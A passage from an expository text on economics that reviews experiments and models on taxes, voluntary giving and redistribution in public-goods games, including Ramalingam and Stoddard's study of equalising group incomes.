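Czarnik's poorer students received more from gifts than from the tax when much of the tax revenue was lost. In pairs where one student had 30 zloty and the other had 15, and 30% of the revenue was lost, gifts made up 0.64 of the average gain of 0.80 zloty. Since every pair could vote for a tax, the experiment cannot show whether people would have given more if a tax had not been an option.

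*The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* examines this question theoretically. Its players have different incomes, and their ranks can change over time. Each period, they choose how much to put into a common fund that the group divides equally. Rich players give because they may be poor later. If anyone breaks the agreed norm, the others stop giving for good.

A government first sets a proportional income tax and returns the revenue in equal amounts, minus a share lost to running costs. Without running costs, the best policy would be to tax away all income and divide it equally, leaving no role for voluntary giving.

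The best tax then depends on whether voluntary giving can survive:

- If the players are too impatient to keep to the norm at any tax rate, only the government redistributes, and the best tax rises with inequality.
- If they can keep to it at some rate, the government sets the tax exactly where the norm becomes sustainable. This tax is lower when incomes are more unequal, when people change ranks more often, and when the norm asks more of the rich.

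Public and voluntary redistribution are therefore substitutes in this model, and a government that ignores voluntary giving would set the wrong tax. A tax can crowd out giving partly because a player who breaks the norm loses the others' gifts but still receives a share of the tax revenue, which makes the penalty milder. But the tax also takes income from the rich, who have the most to gain by breaking the norm, so the total effect depends on the parameter values.

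In the paper's numerical example, voluntary giving is sustainable at a lower level of inequality when people change ranks less often. This is puzzling because the paper's main result is that more frequent changes make giving easier to sustain. The model also takes the norm as given, so it does not cover a tax that changes what people think they owe each other.

### Pooling when some players are richer

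Equal-split pooling gives rich and poor players the same return on contributing, but it also redistributes part of what the rich started with. A player's net payment into the pool is:

p × (tokens the player kept − average number of tokens kept)

A rich player who only matches the others' contributions is a net payer into the pool. If one of the five players has 3 tokens and the others have 1 each, with r = 3 and p = 0.5, and everyone contributes one token, each player gets 3 from the pot. The rich player has 5 before pooling, pays 0.8 net and ends with 4.2, while the others end with 3.2. If the rich player contributes all 3 tokens instead, each player gets 4.2 from the pot and has no tokens left over, so payoffs are already equal and the pool transfers nothing.

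The rich player also ends with 4.2 in both cases, because contributing breaks even at this pooled share. The other four each gain one token if the rich player contributes everything.

This makes rich players the most likely to leave a voluntary pool. A player gains from full cooperation, compared with no contributions and no pool, only if their starting amount is below r times the average, which is 4.2 tokens in the example. A player who starts with more would lose even if everyone cooperated, and pooling could not compensate them because there would be nothing to redistribute.

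### Evening out what players start with

A government could also redistribute the tokens before people decide what to contribute. In 1983 the economist Peter Warr argued that this would not change the total amount of a public good that people provide voluntarily, because they would raise or lower their contributions by exactly the amount they gained or lost.

In the game with diminishing private value, two players who each have 50 points will each keep 40 and contribute 10. If 5 points move from one to the other, they have 45 and 55 but both still keep 40, so the total contribution remains 20. This holds only while both contribute. If one has 35 points and the other 65, the poorer player keeps everything and the richer contributes 25, so making them equal would lower the total from 25 to 20.

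*Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?* (Ramalingam and Stoddard, 2021) cites two experiments with games of this general type. Maurice and others found that redistribution left total contributions unchanged when inequality was small. Rouaix and others found that equalising very unequal incomes lowered total contributions.

In experiments with the linear game, unequal groups tend to contribute less than equal ones, so Ramalingam and Stoddard expected equalisation to help. They gave 78 groups of four students 20 rounds with one distribution of tokens, followed by 20 more in which some groups received a new one. Each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member. The table shows the share of the group's tokens that its members contributed:

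| Tokens in rounds 1–20 | Tokens in rounds 21–40 | Contributed, rounds 1–20 | Contributed, rounds 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | unchanged | 54% | 39% |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | unchanged | 26% | 22% |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 25% | 22% |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 20, 80, 80, 80 | 23% | 18% |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 50, 50, 80, 80 | 25% | 25% |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 22% | 21% |

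Equalising the tokens did not raise contributions. Players who had been rich gave about a fifth of their tokens both before and after, while the share given by those who had been poor fell from 40% to 24%. Adding tokens for the poor without taking any from the rich raised the number of tokens contributed in two of the three cases, but not the share of tokens contributed.

The rich had little reason to cooperate in the unequal groups because they already had 80, the amount each member would earn if all four contributed everything. After equalisation, full cooperation would have raised everyone from 50 to 80, but the former rich did not respond to this incentive. The groups may have learned not to expect much from each other. Ramalingam and Stoddard (2024) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study, which added an analysis of players' beliefs. In a further test, groups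 that started equal and then became unequal contributed less, so a history of equality did not sustain cooperation.

The always-equal condition had only 10 groups, and their contributions started unusually high, so the gap between them and the equalised groups is somewhat uncertain. This does not affect the comparison with groups that stayed unequal. The return on contributing stayed at −0.6 throughout. Equal-split pooling would have made it positive only if groups had pooled more than 80% of their payoffs.
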